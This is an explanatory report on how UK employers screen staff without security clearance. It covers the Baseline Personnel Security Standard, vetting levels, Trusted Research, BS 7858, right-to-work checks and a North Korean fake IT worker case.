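# Screening staff without security clearance: the UK Baseline Personnel Security Standard and Trusted Research guidance

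## What the baseline standard and Trusted Research are, and what clearance adds

Personnel screening is the checks an employer makes on someone before giving them a job and the access that comes with it. The UK government reserves its most intrusive form, national security vetting (NSV), for people whose posts give access to classified or otherwise sensitive assets. Most employers use lighter screening. Government and its suppliers follow the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), a set of four checks made before employment starts. Universities and research companies can also use Trusted Research, official guidance on protecting international research collaboration from theft, misuse and exploitation.

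The baseline standard and Trusted Research both stem from a concern about insiders. An insider is a permanent, temporary or contract worker who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. The definition is based on access and purpose, so it covers both someone who joined in order to steal and an employee of ten years who starts copying files after a quarrel.

When a candidate isn't vetted for security clearance, British employers end up asking whether the person's account of themselves is true and whether a foreign state could gain something through them. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) addresses the first question but barely covers the second, which the Trusted Research guidance addresses.

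### The Baseline Personnel Security Standard

*Everything you need to know about BPSS clearance*, from the trade site Security Cleared Jobs, dates the standard to 2006, when it replaced an earlier Basic Check. The government has revised it several times since. The update log of the Cabinet Office's *Government baseline personnel security standard* (2014) lists its first publication on the government website in April 2014, a revision for the data protection rules of May 2018, and version 7.0 in June 2024, which was still the current text in September 2026.

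In version 7.0 the UK Government (2024) lists the four checks:

- identity
- the right to work in the UK
- employment history, for at least the previous three years
- criminal record, limited to unspent convictions, meaning those whose legal rehabilitation period has not ended

The employer runs the baseline checks, or pays a supplier to, once the candidate has accepted a provisional offer. Employers must normally wait until the candidate passes before making a formal offer, and they may not use the checks to narrow down applicants. The checks apply to everyone who works in or for government: civil servants, members of the armed forces, temporary staff, contractors and suppliers.

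The standard is meant to ensure that people are entitled to take the job, to protect government property and information, and to provide a basis for vetting where a post also needs a clearance. It addresses the risks of identity fraud, illegal working and invented employment history. None of its four checks covers debts, family or friends abroad.

If a check raises a concern, or the employer cannot complete it (because the candidate has lived in Britain for only a year, for example), the employer can hire the person and manage the risk, or decline to hire them. The Cabinet Office expects the employer to make every effort to complete the check first, and to keep a record for audit of how it handled any gap. A conviction does not automatically rule a candidate out.

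Passing the baseline check gives modest access. According to *Government security vetting*, a guide from the Institute for Government think tank, government information falls into three classes by the harm a leak would do. Most of it is OFFICIAL, and a leak would cause moderate damage at worst. The loss of SECRET material could threaten someone's life or harm the country's security or foreign relations. The loss of TOP SECRET material could cause deaths or do "exceptionally grave damage".

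BPSS gives routine access only to OFFICIAL material. This normally includes more sensitive material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. For example, the courts service, HMCTS, does not usually require more than BPSS for it, but enforces strict need-to-know controls and expects the staff concerned to have extra awareness training. Staff with only BPSS can see SECRET material by exception, under supervision, after the security team has authorised it in writing. They cannot see TOP SECRET material or hold any role in which they could put together a comprehensive picture of a SECRET plan, policy or project. The restriction on roles stops employers from using many small exceptions to give staff regular access to SECRET material.

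A pass also has no expiry date. The UK Government expects employers to repeat the checks only in certain cases, such as a move to another organisation, a break in service of more than 12 months, a time-limited right to work or a declared change of circumstances. Someone who passed in 2016 and has stayed with the same employer may never have been checked again. Nor can anyone withdraw a pass, because it certifies only a check made before employment. The security team has to deal with any later concerns by other means.

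### What national security vetting adds

The government states explicitly that BPSS is not a clearance, though job sites refer to "BPSS clearance". BPSS assesses whether a person is suitable to employ, whereas NSV assesses whether they are suitable to hold a security clearance. For nearly all clearances, an employer must finish the BPSS identity and right-to-work checks before a vetting application can begin, and all four BPSS checks before the person can receive the clearance.

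The table follows the UK Government's *National security vetting*. The airport check is separate from the other levels. Each level listed below the Counter Terrorist Check broadly includes the enquiries made for the level above it.

| Level | Who needs it | Main enquiries beyond the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation Check (AC) | People with unescorted access to restricted areas of UK airports, and some aviation security staff | Five years of history instead of three; records held by government |
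| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) or Level 1B | People close to public figures at risk of terrorist attack, or with access to sites or information of interest to terrorists | Security questionnaire; spent convictions; Security Service records |
| Security Check (SC) | People with long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access to SECRET assets | Credit and financial history |
| Enhanced Security Check (eSC) | Holders of certain agreed posts, such as those with SECRET codeword material | Detailed interview; full review of finances; internet questionnaire |
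| Developed Vetting (DV) | People with frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET assets | Interviews with referees and further enquiries |
| Enhanced Developed Vetting (eDV) | Holders of a very small number of agreed posts | Interview with a supervisor; questions on family and travel |

Ordinary employers cannot use some of these sources, most clearly the records of the Security Service (MI5). Under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, they must also treat a spent conviction as if the offence had never happened, with exceptions for national security work and some other jobs.

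A company can also buy a credit report and interview a candidate, but security vetting goes into more depth. UK Security Vetting (UKSV) is the agency that carries out most vetting. Its guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, warns that an interviewee may have to produce three months of bank and card statements, along with details of loans, mortgage and savings. At the higher levels, the financial review also covers the applicant's joint position with a spouse or partner. The interview usually lasts about three hours and covers loyalty, honesty, drug use, general political views, foreign travel, hobbies and the influence of relatives. It aims to find anything that could expose the person to bribery or blackmail. An employer who tried to do the same would soon face problems under discrimination and data protection law.

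UK Security Vetting (UKSV) also talks to people other than the applicant. In the version of *United Kingdom Security Vetting* for referees and hiring managers, UKSV asks referees to set aside around 45 minutes and warns that its enquiries will extend beyond the people the applicant named.

The vetting of Peter Mandelson, whom the government appointed ambassador to Washington, illustrates what clearance vetting can find. A source told the Guardian, according to LBC's *Peter Mandelson's links to China, Russia and Israel flagged by vetting agency*, that UKSV had flagged his links to China's finance minister, a sanctioned Russian oligarch and a former Israeli military intelligence general, as well as a £1m loan he received to invest in an Israeli start-up. UKSV recommended refusing the clearance, but the Foreign Office granted it. A passport, a reference and a certificate of unspent convictions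 would not have shown these links or the loan.

The Foreign Office could do that because UKSV's finding was a recommendation. In a written answer to Parliament in June 2026, *Public Appointments*, Jarvis (2026) said that the department concerned is accountable for appointments and the vetting risks that go with them. This may change. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, reports that on 17 April 2026 the government suspended the Foreign Office's right to overrule UKSV, and later extended the suspension to all departments. The suspension is to last until Sir Adrian Fulford completes the inquiry described in the UK Government's *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026).

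Unlike a BPSS pass, a clearance must be reviewed periodically. Departments must formally review SC after ten years, or sooner for holders at some contractors, and DV after seven. They can also review or withdraw either clearance earlier. UK Security Vetting cautions that a clearance does not guarantee future reliability.

### Who can sponsor a clearance

People cannot apply for their own clearance, and a company cannot simply order it for an employee. Each application needs a sponsor, usually a human resources officer or a company security controller, who confirms that the role requires clearance and that the baseline checks are complete. The sponsoring authority then owns the clearance, so employees do not keep it as a personal qualification when they leave.

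According to the sponsor page of UK Security Vetting's (UKSV) *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, sponsors must have their accounts authorised by either a department's own security authority or the site security controller of a contractor with Facility Security Clearance. This clearance is the government's approval for a company to hold classified material on its premises. UKSV returns any application without a valid sponsor.

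A contractor that needs vetted staff but stores nothing classified can apply for a different status, Industry Personnel Security Assurance. The eligibility rules in the Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance Accreditation and Ongoing Assurance Guide* (2021) are demanding:

- a legitimate need to supply vetted workers for government contracts, or a pending application for Facility Security Clearance
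- at least 20 vetted people, or a forecast of reaching that number within three years
- vetting operations based in the UK
- an existing contract with the Ministry of Defence or a foreign equivalent, with one of their subcontractors, or with an international defence organisation
- at least one board director who is British and lives in the UK

Smaller contractors can still do cleared work, because the organisation that needs the clearance can sponsor their staff. But every route to clearance starts with a government or defence customer. A drug company or AI developer without one has no grounds to apply, even if it has secrets that a foreign intelligence service would pay a great deal for.

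Another reason for this, besides rationing, is that clearance continues after the initial check. The state relies on the sponsor to watch over cleared people for years afterwards, report incidents and changes in their lives, and say when they leave. Most of the Industry Security Assurance Centre's guide covers this aftercare, and the centre asks companies for yearly figures on incidents and on travel to high-threat countries.

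UK Security Vetting says companies do not need clearances to bid for government work and can request them during the contracting process. According to the Institute for Government, BPSS takes weeks or less, while DV sometimes takes more than six months.

### Employers bound by contract, and employers who copy

A private organisation comes under BPSS through its contracts. Departments must agree with each supplier who does what, and the supplier may impose the same requirement on its subcontractors. Risk Ledger's supplier questionnaire, *Do you apply the HMG Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), or equivalent* (2026), covers only people "working with or on behalf of UK Government". A company could therefore truthfully answer yes while screening the rest of its workforce differently or barely at all.

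Loughborough University's *BPSS Guidance*, updated in September 2025, requires BPSS for a role only if the university's contract with the outside party explicitly requires it for the staff assigned to the work. The individual named on the contract is responsible for ensuring that staff meet the requirement. The school or department examines identity documents and three years of history, and the HR director or a delegate approves the result. Doctoral researchers go through the same process, with a right-to-study check in place of the right-to-work check. Existing staff who move onto such a project must pass the checks before starting on it.

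Other employers can copy BPSS voluntarily. The four checks need no permission from the state. UK employers must check the right to work anyway, and any of them can ask for references and a basic disclosure, the criminal record certificate that shows only unspent convictions. An employer that copies BPSS doesn't have to account to a government customer for how well it carries out the checks. It can cover ten years of history instead of three, drop a check for junior posts, or use another model such as BS 7858, the British Standard for screening people in security-sensitive work. Copying BPSS does not give an employer access to government information, which still depends on having government work.

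### Trusted Research

Loughborough's rule does not require BPSS checks for an engineer working on a charity's grant with no government clause in the contract, even if a foreign military would want the results. If she were checked anyway, the checks would confirm her identity and employment history but would not show who funds her collaborators.

*Trusted Research*, which began in 2019, addresses that kind of exposure. Two government bodies publish it jointly: the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA, formerly CPNI), which advises organisations on physical and personnel security, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on cyber security. The guidance is written for researchers, university staff and funding bodies, with separate guides for senior university leaders, for industry and for academics who travel or work with partners overseas. It warns that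 a state-backed actor may obtain research "through legitimate means or not". Legitimate means such as a joint project or a paid visit can carry knowledge abroad without anyone lying or breaking the law, so a check for lies and convictions would not detect it.

According to NPSA and NCSC, 60.4% of UK research outputs in 2021 had an international co-author. Between 2018 and 2021, collaborations with China grew by 34.7%, compared with 8.2% for the United States and 8.9% for Germany. The two agencies also cite a survey by ARMA, the research managers' association, in which 84% of research organisations had begun to adapt their processes to the risks. The survey figure doesn't show whether the new processes are effective.

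Trusted Research is advice, not vetting, so nobody passes or fails it and it gives universities no access to Security Service records. It focuses on research collaborations, so an employer must adapt it somewhat to screen job applicants. The employer must judge what a past post at a foreign university or a scholarship from a foreign government implies about a particular applicant, relying mostly on public information and what the applicant chooses to disclose.

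## Choosing the level of checks for a post

An employer that copies BPSS can require more or fewer checks than the standard does, and most workforces have posts that justify each choice. A systems administrator, unlike a receptionist, can copy every file the company holds. NPSA therefore advises employers to work out what a post gives access to before deciding what to check.

### What a post gives access to

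NPSA's method for this is the role-based risk assessment. According to NPSA's *Role-based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* (2023) and the example that goes with it, the employer should:

1. List its assets, such as buildings, equipment, data and people with rare skills, and mark the critical ones. At an AI developer, these would include the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.
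2. Identify who might want to steal or damage those assets, and whether they could.
3. Describe specific acts by insiders. NPSA suggests five headings: unauthorised disclosure, corrupting a process (to allow fraud, for example), giving a third party access, physical sabotage and electronic sabotage.
4. Score each act from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, allowing for existing safeguards.
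5. Note which posts have the access that the act requires.
6. Plot the scores on a five-by-five grid, rank the risks and choose measures against them.

The employer should repeat the review at least once a year, and sooner after a major incident or a change in the threat. The security team has to do the review with staff who know the assets well.

NPSA's *Illustrative Role-based Risk Assessment case study in a Small Medium Enterprise* assesses risks at a fictional manufacturer with about 500 staff. The risk of a member of staff sending research data to a competitor scores 3 for likelihood, partly because rivals are trying to recruit the research team, and 4 for impact, because the loss would seriously damage the company's viability. It gets the highest priority, and the posts listed against it are the research team and IT support. The risk of an HR employee inventing a colleague to collect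 bogus wages ranks near the bottom. It scores 1 for likelihood, because a senior person has to authorise each new record and most of the office know each other, and 2 for impact.

The exercise identifies people who would not stand out on an organisation chart. IT support at this company consists of one on-site contractor and a remote call centre, yet it is listed against all five disclosure risks. Cleaners are listed against sabotage of the production line because anyone in the building can walk onto the factory floor.

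The scores are judgements, and the priorities aren't calculated from them. Leaking the customer database to a British competitor scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact and gets priority 2, while selling staff details scores 2 for likelihood and 4 for impact and gets priority 3. NPSA therefore asks assessors to write down the assumptions behind each score.

Neither document converts a score into a level of screening. For the invented company, NPSA suggests better auditing of its databases, a pass system for the factory floor and a campaign on IT security. Pre-employment checks would do little about several of the company's risks, which come from accidents or from existing staff who resent recent redundancies. Closer checks make most sense for posts where a dishonest recruit could do serious harm that would be hard to prevent with other controls.

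### NPSA's three levels

NPSA's *Employment Screening* (2023) is a guide for operators of critical national infrastructure, though NPSA also offers it to other businesses. It has three levels of checks, and each level includes the checks in the one before:

- Minimum: proof of identity, confirmation of residency and the right to work in the UK, and a form on which applicants declare their own criminal record.
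- Medium: a basic disclosure, the most recent academic qualifications, relevant professional qualifications, a reference from the most recent employer with dates of employment (at least three years, preferably five), and a media search, which includes what the applicant has posted online.
- High: confirmation from employers of dates, posts held and reasons for leaving, references from line managers if possible, and financial enquiries.

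The minimum level is weaker than BPSS. It includes no check on employment history, and the employer cannot detect a false declaration about convictions without applying for a basic disclosure. The medium level goes further than BPSS, mainly because of the media search.

The levels are a starting point. NPSA lists financial enquiries at the high level, for example, but does not consider them a core part of pre-employment screening and expects employers to use them mostly for sensitive posts, particularly those that involve handling money. An employer could reasonably leave them out for a researcher who needs every other check on the list.

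Some employers run the same checks on every recruit. NPSA objects that this can delay recruitment unnecessarily. It can also leave the riskiest posts, such as systems administrator, with too few checks, because an employer looking for one level it can afford for everybody, including receptionists, will probably choose a low one.

If the level of checks depends on the post, it also needs reviewing when staff change posts. NPSA's *Employment Screening* web page, updated in November 2025, extends screening to staff who change roles within an organisation. Without rescreening, someone could join in a junior post with minimal checks and later transfer to one that requires far more.

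### Comparison with BPSS and BS 7858

BS 7858 is the main alternative to BPSS for private employers. According to its publisher, the British Standards Institution (BSI), it was originally for the security industry, and the 2019 revision extended it to any workplace where an insider could steal or damage assets or threaten people's safety. Some insurers require it. The National Security Inspectorate (NSI), which certifies security companies, quotes the main clauses in its bulletin *Publication of BS 7858:2019* (2019).

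| Level or standard | Period covered | Longest unverified gap | Criminal record | Finances | Work before completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPSA minimum | None set | None set | Self-declaration | None | NPSA prefers completion first, but accepts controlled access |
| NPSA medium | At least 3 years, preferably 5 | Employer decides | Basic disclosure | None | As above |
| NPSA high | At least 3 years, preferably 5 | Employer decides | Basic disclosure | Credit history, court judgments, directorships | As above |
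| BPSS 7.0 | 3 years | Under 6 months in total | Basic disclosure | None | Normally only for people who have passed before |
| BS 7858:2019 | 5 or 10 years | 31 days | Usually a basic disclosure | Court judgments and insolvency | Yes, once the employer has verified 3 years |

NPSA's guide misleadingly gives the minimum screening period under BS 7858 as three years. The clauses that NSI quotes allow three years of verified history only for a conditional start, and full screening covers at least five years. An employer that relied on NPSA's summary could check two years too few.

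BS 7858 is much stricter than BPSS about gaps in a candidate's history. Under BPSS, an employer need not seek evidence for five months out of work, whereas BS 7858 allows no unverified period longer than 31 days. Candidates who lack records for a longer period can swear a statutory declaration before a solicitor. The declaration can cover at most six months of the most recent five years, and senior management must approve it.

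Under BS 7858, employers also check names against sanctions lists, other watchlists and fraud databases. The financial search covers only public records and is not a credit check, so it would miss someone with large debts who was keeping up with repayments.

The 2019 revision dropped character references because BSI considered them too easy to abuse. NPSA still suggests a personal reference from someone such as a doctor or lawyer when an employer's reference is unavailable.

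Employers should check which edition they are using. NPSA's guide dates from April 2023 and describes version 6.0 of BPSS, not the current 7.0, though the four checks are the same. It is less clear whether BSI's 2019 edition of BS 7858, *Screening of individuals working in a secure environment*, is current. A catalogue entry lists it as the latest edition, but a page on BSI's standards development site labels the same text "Withdrawn Standard" and names no replacement. Employers would be sensible to ask BSI before naming an edition in a contract. BSI sells the text for £232.

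### When the person can start

Under BPSS, an employer makes a first-time candidate a provisional offer and carries out the checks before making a formal one. The employer must warn the candidate that refusing the checks will end the offer.

Someone who has passed BPSS before can start work before all the new checks are finished. The new employer must complete the identity and right-to-work checks first, but it can run any additional checks while the person is in post. It should finish those within three months and make clear that the job depends on passing them. The UK Government gives the example of public services that need large numbers of contractors quickly.

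The three months are therefore not a grace period for new recruits. The new employer can decide, according to its own appetite for risk, whether to repeat the criminal record and employment history checks on someone who has passed before. If it doesn't repeat them, it could miss a conviction since the last check unless the person declares it.

BS 7858 allows even first-time recruits to start work before full screening is complete. The employer has 12 weeks to finish five-year screening and 16 weeks to finish ten-year screening. Management can approve up to four more weeks if written requests for information are still unanswered, but not because of a shortage of screening staff. If screening is still incomplete after that, the person should not continue in the post.

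A new employee could easily copy files in twelve weeks, so a conditional start makes sense only if the employer limits access until the checks are done. NPSA prefers employers to finish all checks before the start date. If the employer cannot wait, NPSA suggests completing the identity and right-to-work checks first, then giving temporary, managed access until the rest are done.

Version 7.0 of BPSS sets no price or deadline for a first set of checks, although the employer has to allow for the criminal record fee. How long the checks take depends largely on other organisations. NPSA notes that an electronic identity check can take seconds, while a university may need several weeks to confirm a degree.

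### Who decides

Human resources staff usually run the checks. Most results need no interpretation because the information is either true or false, but some require judgement, such as an old debt, an unspent conviction or a former employer that never replies. NPSA advises employers to agree in advance what they will accept, for example by defining an unacceptable credit report, and to put one senior person in charge of the whole process.

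Under both BPSS and BS 7858, some cases go to people outside human resources. Under BPSS, security teams should assess adverse criminal record results and cases where the employer could not complete the checks satisfactorily. Under BS 7858, senior management or someone it has authorised must sign to accept the risk if a candidate is bankrupt, has court judgments above £10,000, or is or was a director of another organisation.

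Screening can easily become a human resources formality. An officer who collects documents has little reason to ask whether an unexplained year in a candidate's history matters more for one post than for another. NPSA says that in many organisations the business manager has the final say when checks are late or incomplete. That manager often has a vacancy to fill, and so has a motive to approve the candidate. For complex cases, NPSA recommends that security, human resources and the manager decide together, with a lawyer if necessary.

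### Screening companies

An employer can pay a specialist company to do the checks. Under BPSS it can outsource the entire process, including the decision to grant a pass. NPSA and BS 7858 leave the employment decision with the employer. NSI's code of practice for screening companies (2020) requires the companies' staff to understand that they only advise whether the screening is satisfactorily complete.

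When an employer uses a screening company, there is a risk that nobody checks how the company works. NPSA warns that competition puts screening companies under pressure to produce results quickly. It suggests speaking to a company's existing clients and asking the company which records it can search, how it handles inconsistent results and what screening its own staff undergo.

The Security Industry Authority (SIA), which regulates private security, gives more exact instructions to firms in its approved contractor scheme. These firms should name BS 7858 in the contract, audit the screening process, and check that the provider holds certification or that its staff have training certificates. They should also obtain a file that accounts for every stage of screening, not just a certificate of completion.

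BS 7858 requires the screener to find the former employer's telephone number independently rather than ring the number on the application form, which might belong to a friend of the candidate. The file can show whether the screener did this, but a certificate shows only that the provider considers its work finished.

ProtectUK, a police advice site, recommends regular audits of outside screeners. The contract has to allow these audits. NPSA's *Protected Procurement Contracts Checklist* covers whether the employer has reserved the right to audit a supplier's security both regularly and after any incident.

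BS 7858 also allows a screening file to follow a person from job to job, but each new employer must review the file against the standard. Accepting it without a review does not count as screening.

### Contractors

NPSA says contractors should undergo the same level of screening as permanent employees with the same access. The hiring organisation can screen them itself, require the contracting company to do so, or appoint a third party. In each case, the contract should state the screening requirement. If the contracting company does the screening, NPSA advises adding financial penalties for inadequate screening and applying the same terms to subcontractors. The contracting company should also refer any adverse finding to the hiring organisation before engaging the person.

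NPSA suggests that the two companies exchange names and photographs so that staff at the site can confirm that the person who arrives is the one who was screened. If a contractor returns for a second engagement, the hiring organisation should ask what has changed since the first, or repeat the checks if the absence was long.

Employers are tempted to relax these rules when work is urgent. Professional Security's *Contractor guidance*, a trade press report on advice from NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, accepts that business pressures may force an organisation to use reduced or alternative measures. The organisation then has to assess the risk and choose other protections, and it remains responsible for the risk whatever the agency supplying the contractors has promised. NPSA's main alternative is to escort unscreened contractors on site or confine them to certain zones.

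### The verification record

BPSS requires a verification record for each person who passes, and a new employer may ask for it when that person transfers. NPSA's model form shows what such a record contains:

- the person's names, address, date and place of birth, and current and former nationalities
- each identity document examined, with its date of issue
- each referee, with their relationship to the applicant and how long they have known them
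- the results of the checks on employment history, immigration status, criminal record and qualifications
- the name, post and signature of the person who examined the identity documents

The signature makes one named person answerable for having seen the documents. NPSA also wants a written reason for every decision to grant or refuse employment, in case of an audit or a challenge by the applicant. Under BPSS, an employer who rejects someone must record the decision and tell them the outcome.

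BS 7858 adds a progress sheet for each person. For anyone who has started work conditionally, the file must prominently show the date their job ends if screening is still incomplete. The employer keeps the file throughout employment and the main records for seven years afterwards. If a candidate fails the preliminary checks, the employer keeps their file for at least 12 months.

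## Verifying identity and the right to work

NPSA advises employers to check identity first and to go no further until they are satisfied. Every later check relies on the name the applicant has given. If that name belongs to someone else, the employer may receive a good reference, confirmation of a genuine degree and a clean criminal record certificate that all relate to the wrong person.

### The three elements of identity

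NPSA divides a person's identity into three elements:

- Biometric identity: physical features unique to the person, such as face, fingerprints, voice and DNA.
- Attributed identity: the details a person receives at birth, such as name, place of birth and parents' names.
- Biographical identity: the record of the person's life since then, including addresses, education, jobs and marriage.

The employer needs evidence that the applicant's name, biography and biometric details all belong to the same person. Someone who invents a name must also invent a biography, which is hard to do convincingly. An applicant who steals a real person's identity gets both ready-made, and only the biometric details are wrong. The employer will not notice the theft if it never compares the applicant's face with a reliable document.

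According to NPSA, people use false identities to avoid detection, make money dishonestly, escape debts or taxes, or illegally obtain genuine documents. "Breeder documents" such as birth certificates, which may have few security features, can help them get a passport. A passport can therefore be genuine even though its holder lied to obtain it.

NPSA's *Employment Screening Quick Guide* (2023) warns that hostile states, terrorists and organised criminals use forged documents to gain access through employment. It tells employers to be "100% certain" of a person's identity. Most employers could not be that certain, since often only experts can spot a sophisticated forgery, as NPSA's longer guide accepts. A more realistic aim is to combine checks with different weaknesses.

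### Documents and databases

For a paper check, NPSA suggests an official document with a photograph and another that shows the applicant's current address. Passports, driving licences and national identity cards are the best photographic documents because they are hard to forge and their issuers require proof of identity. NPSA advises against accepting copies unless a solicitor has certified them.

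Staff need training to inspect documents properly. They should compare each one with a genuine example and look for poor printing or missing watermarks. NPSA recommends magnifiers and ultraviolet lights, which are fairly cheap.

The BPSS rules are similar. The employer must see evidence of the person's full name, date of birth and address, verify photo identification and keep a copy. If the employer inspects the documents physically, it must do so on or before the person's first day of work. The employer can use a government-approved digital identity service instead of the physical check or alongside it, but is still responsible for satisfying itself about the result.

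Another method is to search databases, such as the electoral register and credit records, for the name, date of birth and addresses the applicant has given. A long and varied history suggests that the identity is real, while a thin one may mean it was invented. The search doesn't show that the identity belongs to the applicant, so NPSA tells employers to question the applicant about what they found. An impostor may not know where the real person lived eight years ago, although a well-prepared one could find out.

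Database searches also raise false alarms. Young people and recent arrivals often have no credit history or entry on the electoral register. Some databases contain mistakes, or records of people who have died or left the country. NPSA recommends using both methods for at least some posts.

### Applicants without photo identification

Some honest applicants have no passport or driving licence. Under BPSS, the employer then makes a risk-based decision on whatever evidence the person can provide. The employer can ask for a passport photograph countersigned by someone in a recognised profession or of good standing in the community, who also supplies a written statement.

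BPSS requires the countersignatory to have known the applicant for at least two years, whereas NPSA suggests three. Under both, the employer should contact the countersignatory to confirm that they wrote the statement. The employer would be wise to find the contact details independently, as with a former employer's telephone number. A countersigned photograph does not replace the right-to-work check, which has its own legal requirements.

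### Three ways to check the right to work

An employer that correctly carries out a right-to-work check obtains a statutory excuse, a defence against a civil penalty if the worker turns out to have no permission to work. The employer must finish the check before the person starts work.

The Home Office rewrote its guidance on right to work checks in 2026. *New right-to-work rules in force from 1 October 2026*, a summary by the law firm Harper James, confirms that the final code and guide now apply. The procedures below follow the Home Office's July draft, *DRAFT: Employer's guide to right to work checks* (2026), so employers should compare them with the final text.

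| Method | Who can use it | What the employer does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual document check | People with original documents on the Home Office's lists | Examines the originals, copies them and records the date |
| Digital verification service | Mainly holders of British or Irish passports | Uses a registered provider, then compares the photograph with the person |
| Home Office online check | People with an eVisa, a digital record of immigration status | Enters the person's share code and date of birth, compares the photograph and saves the result |

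For a manual check, the employer must physically hold the original documents. The applicant can be in the room, or can post the documents and join a live video call. A scan or a passport held up to the camera is not enough. The employer checks that the documents look genuine, that the photographs and dates of birth match the person, and that any permission to work is current and covers the job. It keeps copies throughout employment and for two years afterwards.

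A digital verification service can check a current British or Irish passport, or one that expired within the past six months if the provider can authenticate its chip. Under the 2026 rules, an employer that chooses this method must use a provider on the government's register. The employer itself must still look at the photograph, and it remains liable for the penalty if the check does not meet the requirements.

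For the online check, the applicant generates a nine-character share code, which lasts 90 days. The employer must enter it on the Home Office's page for employers. Looking at the applicant's own screen or a printout does not count as a check, presumably because either would be easy to fake.

Most foreign nationals must now prove their right to work online. The Home Office began a wider rollout of eVisas in 2024 and stopped issuing physical residence permits on 31 October that year. People with an eVisa can use only the online service, and an expired residence permit is no longer acceptable. An employer using an old checklist could accept a card that gives it no legal protection.

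If a person has no acceptable document and cannot use the online service, the employer may need to use the Home Office's Employer Checking Service. This mainly helps people with a pending application or appeal, those with permission from Jersey, Guernsey or the Isle of Man, and long-term residents who arrived before 1988. The service aims to reply within five working days. A Positive Verification Notice gives the employer a statutory excuse for six months, after which the employer must check again.

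If a worker's permission is time-limited, the employer must also repeat the check on or before the expiry date, unless the worker has status under the EU Settlement Scheme. If an existing worker has applied for an extension, the employer has up to 28 more days to obtain confirmation, but this grace period does not apply to new recruits.

A company that acquires staff by buying a business inherits the previous employer's statutory excuse, along with any mistakes in its checks. The Home Office allows 60 days after the transfer for new checks. Discrimination law requires employers to check British citizens as well as foreigners. Employers must also treat approval under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which some foreign researchers need, as separate from the right-to-work check.

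### Penalties and the limits of the statutory excuse

NPSA's 2023 guide gives the maximum civil penalty as £20,000 per illegal worker, which is out of date. According to Harper James, the penalty before any reductions is now £45,000 per worker for a first breach and £60,000 for another within three years. The maximum prison sentence for employing someone whom the employer knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is working illegally is five years, but the guide gives it as two.

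Courts can also close a business temporarily, and the Home Office can stop an employer from sponsoring migrants. For a company that recruits researchers worldwide, losing the right to sponsor could cost far more than the fine.

An employer has no statutory excuse if it knows the person cannot lawfully do the work, or if it is "reasonably apparent" that a document is false or that the photograph does not match the person. The Home Office considers a problem reasonably apparent if an untrained person could notice it in a careful but brief inspection, without special equipment.

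The legal standard for right-to-work checks may be fair to a café owner, but it is low for an employer with valuable secrets. An employer deceived by a good forgery can still satisfy the law and avoid a fine, but this does not stop the impostor from stealing its data.

Even a perfect identity and right-to-work check proves only that a particular person may lawfully do a particular job. It is no evidence that the person is loyal or free from pressure. British and Irish citizens pass whatever their circumstances, and most settled migrants never need another check with the same employer.

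### The extension to contractors

Until October 2026, the civil penalty scheme covered only people with a contract of employment. On 29 October 2025, the government opened a consultation on widening the scheme, in a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes parliamentary records. Section 48 of the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 widens the scheme. EIN (2026), an immigration law information service, reports that regulations brought the section into force on 1 October 2026.

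For engagements that start on or after 1 October 2026, the scheme also covers people on a worker's contract, such as agency temps, individual subcontractors, and people who find work through online matching services.

A business can also be liable for workers it has not hired directly if it uses another company's workers to deliver a service it has contracted to provide to a customer. To obtain its own statutory excuse, the business needs written terms that require right-to-work checks, restrict further subcontracting and give it the right to audit. It must also be able to confirm that the people doing the work are the people the other company checked.

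A company that buys a service for internal use does not take on this liability (DLA Piper, *Be Aware UK*, 2026). If a research company hires a cleaning firm or takes temporary staff from an agency, the cleaning firm or agency still has the duty to check them.

The rules also generally exclude people who run an independent business. In the Home Office's example, a client need not check a graphic designer who works for it through her own company. The same reasoning would exclude many freelance software engineers, even if the client gives them access to its source code. A client that verifies these people does so for its own security reasons.

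### Matching the person to the check

An employer can verify an identity correctly and still give access to someone else, because the person interviewed, the person in the passport and the person who logs in may be different people. Under BPSS, an employer that used a digital service or a share code must check that the photograph and personal details are consistent with the person who reports for work.

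Morgan Lewis' *Expansion of UK Right to Work Rules, Part 3* (2026) notes that the new Home Office guidance puts more emphasis on this kind of matching. Employers must take reasonable and proportionate steps to confirm that the person they check is the person who will do the work. The simplest precaution is to keep the photograph from the check and compare it with the person later. Employers can also use facial recognition, but only through a registered provider, and they should offer an alternative to anyone who cannot complete the scan.

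The rules are stricter for contracts that let a worker send a substitute. The employer must check every substitute before they start and cannot delegate the check to the original worker. The Home Office recommends confirming identity again at least once in every shift or 24-hour period. This recommendation is aimed at work such as food delivery, where riders lend their accounts to friends, but remote software jobs carry a similar risk. Colleagues who have only seen a worker on video calls may not notice that someone else is now writing the code.

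### North Korean workers in remote jobs

The best-documented failure of identity checks involves North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under invented or stolen identities. Most of their wages go to the North Korean state, and some workers have also stolen data. They often rely on a helper in the country where they claim to live, who receives the company's laptop and makes them appear local.

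In *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (2024), the American security training company KnowBe4 reported that it had hired a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews, a background check and references. The background check found no problems because the applicant was using a real American's stolen identity. The photograph on the application was a stock picture altered with AI.

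The company sent him a laptop, which began loading malware as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4's security team noticed and isolated the machine within about half an hour. The company reported that he gained no access to its systems and that it lost no data. KnowBe4 gives new staff very limited access at first, which helped prevent harm.

KnowBe4's interviewers confirmed that the man on screen matched the photograph on his application, but he had supplied that photograph himself, so the match did not establish that the identity was his. The background check verified the attributed and biographical elements of the identity, but nobody reliably tied them to his face. Carefully inspecting an original identity document and comparing him with it in person would probably have exposed him, or at least forced him to produce a convincing forgery.

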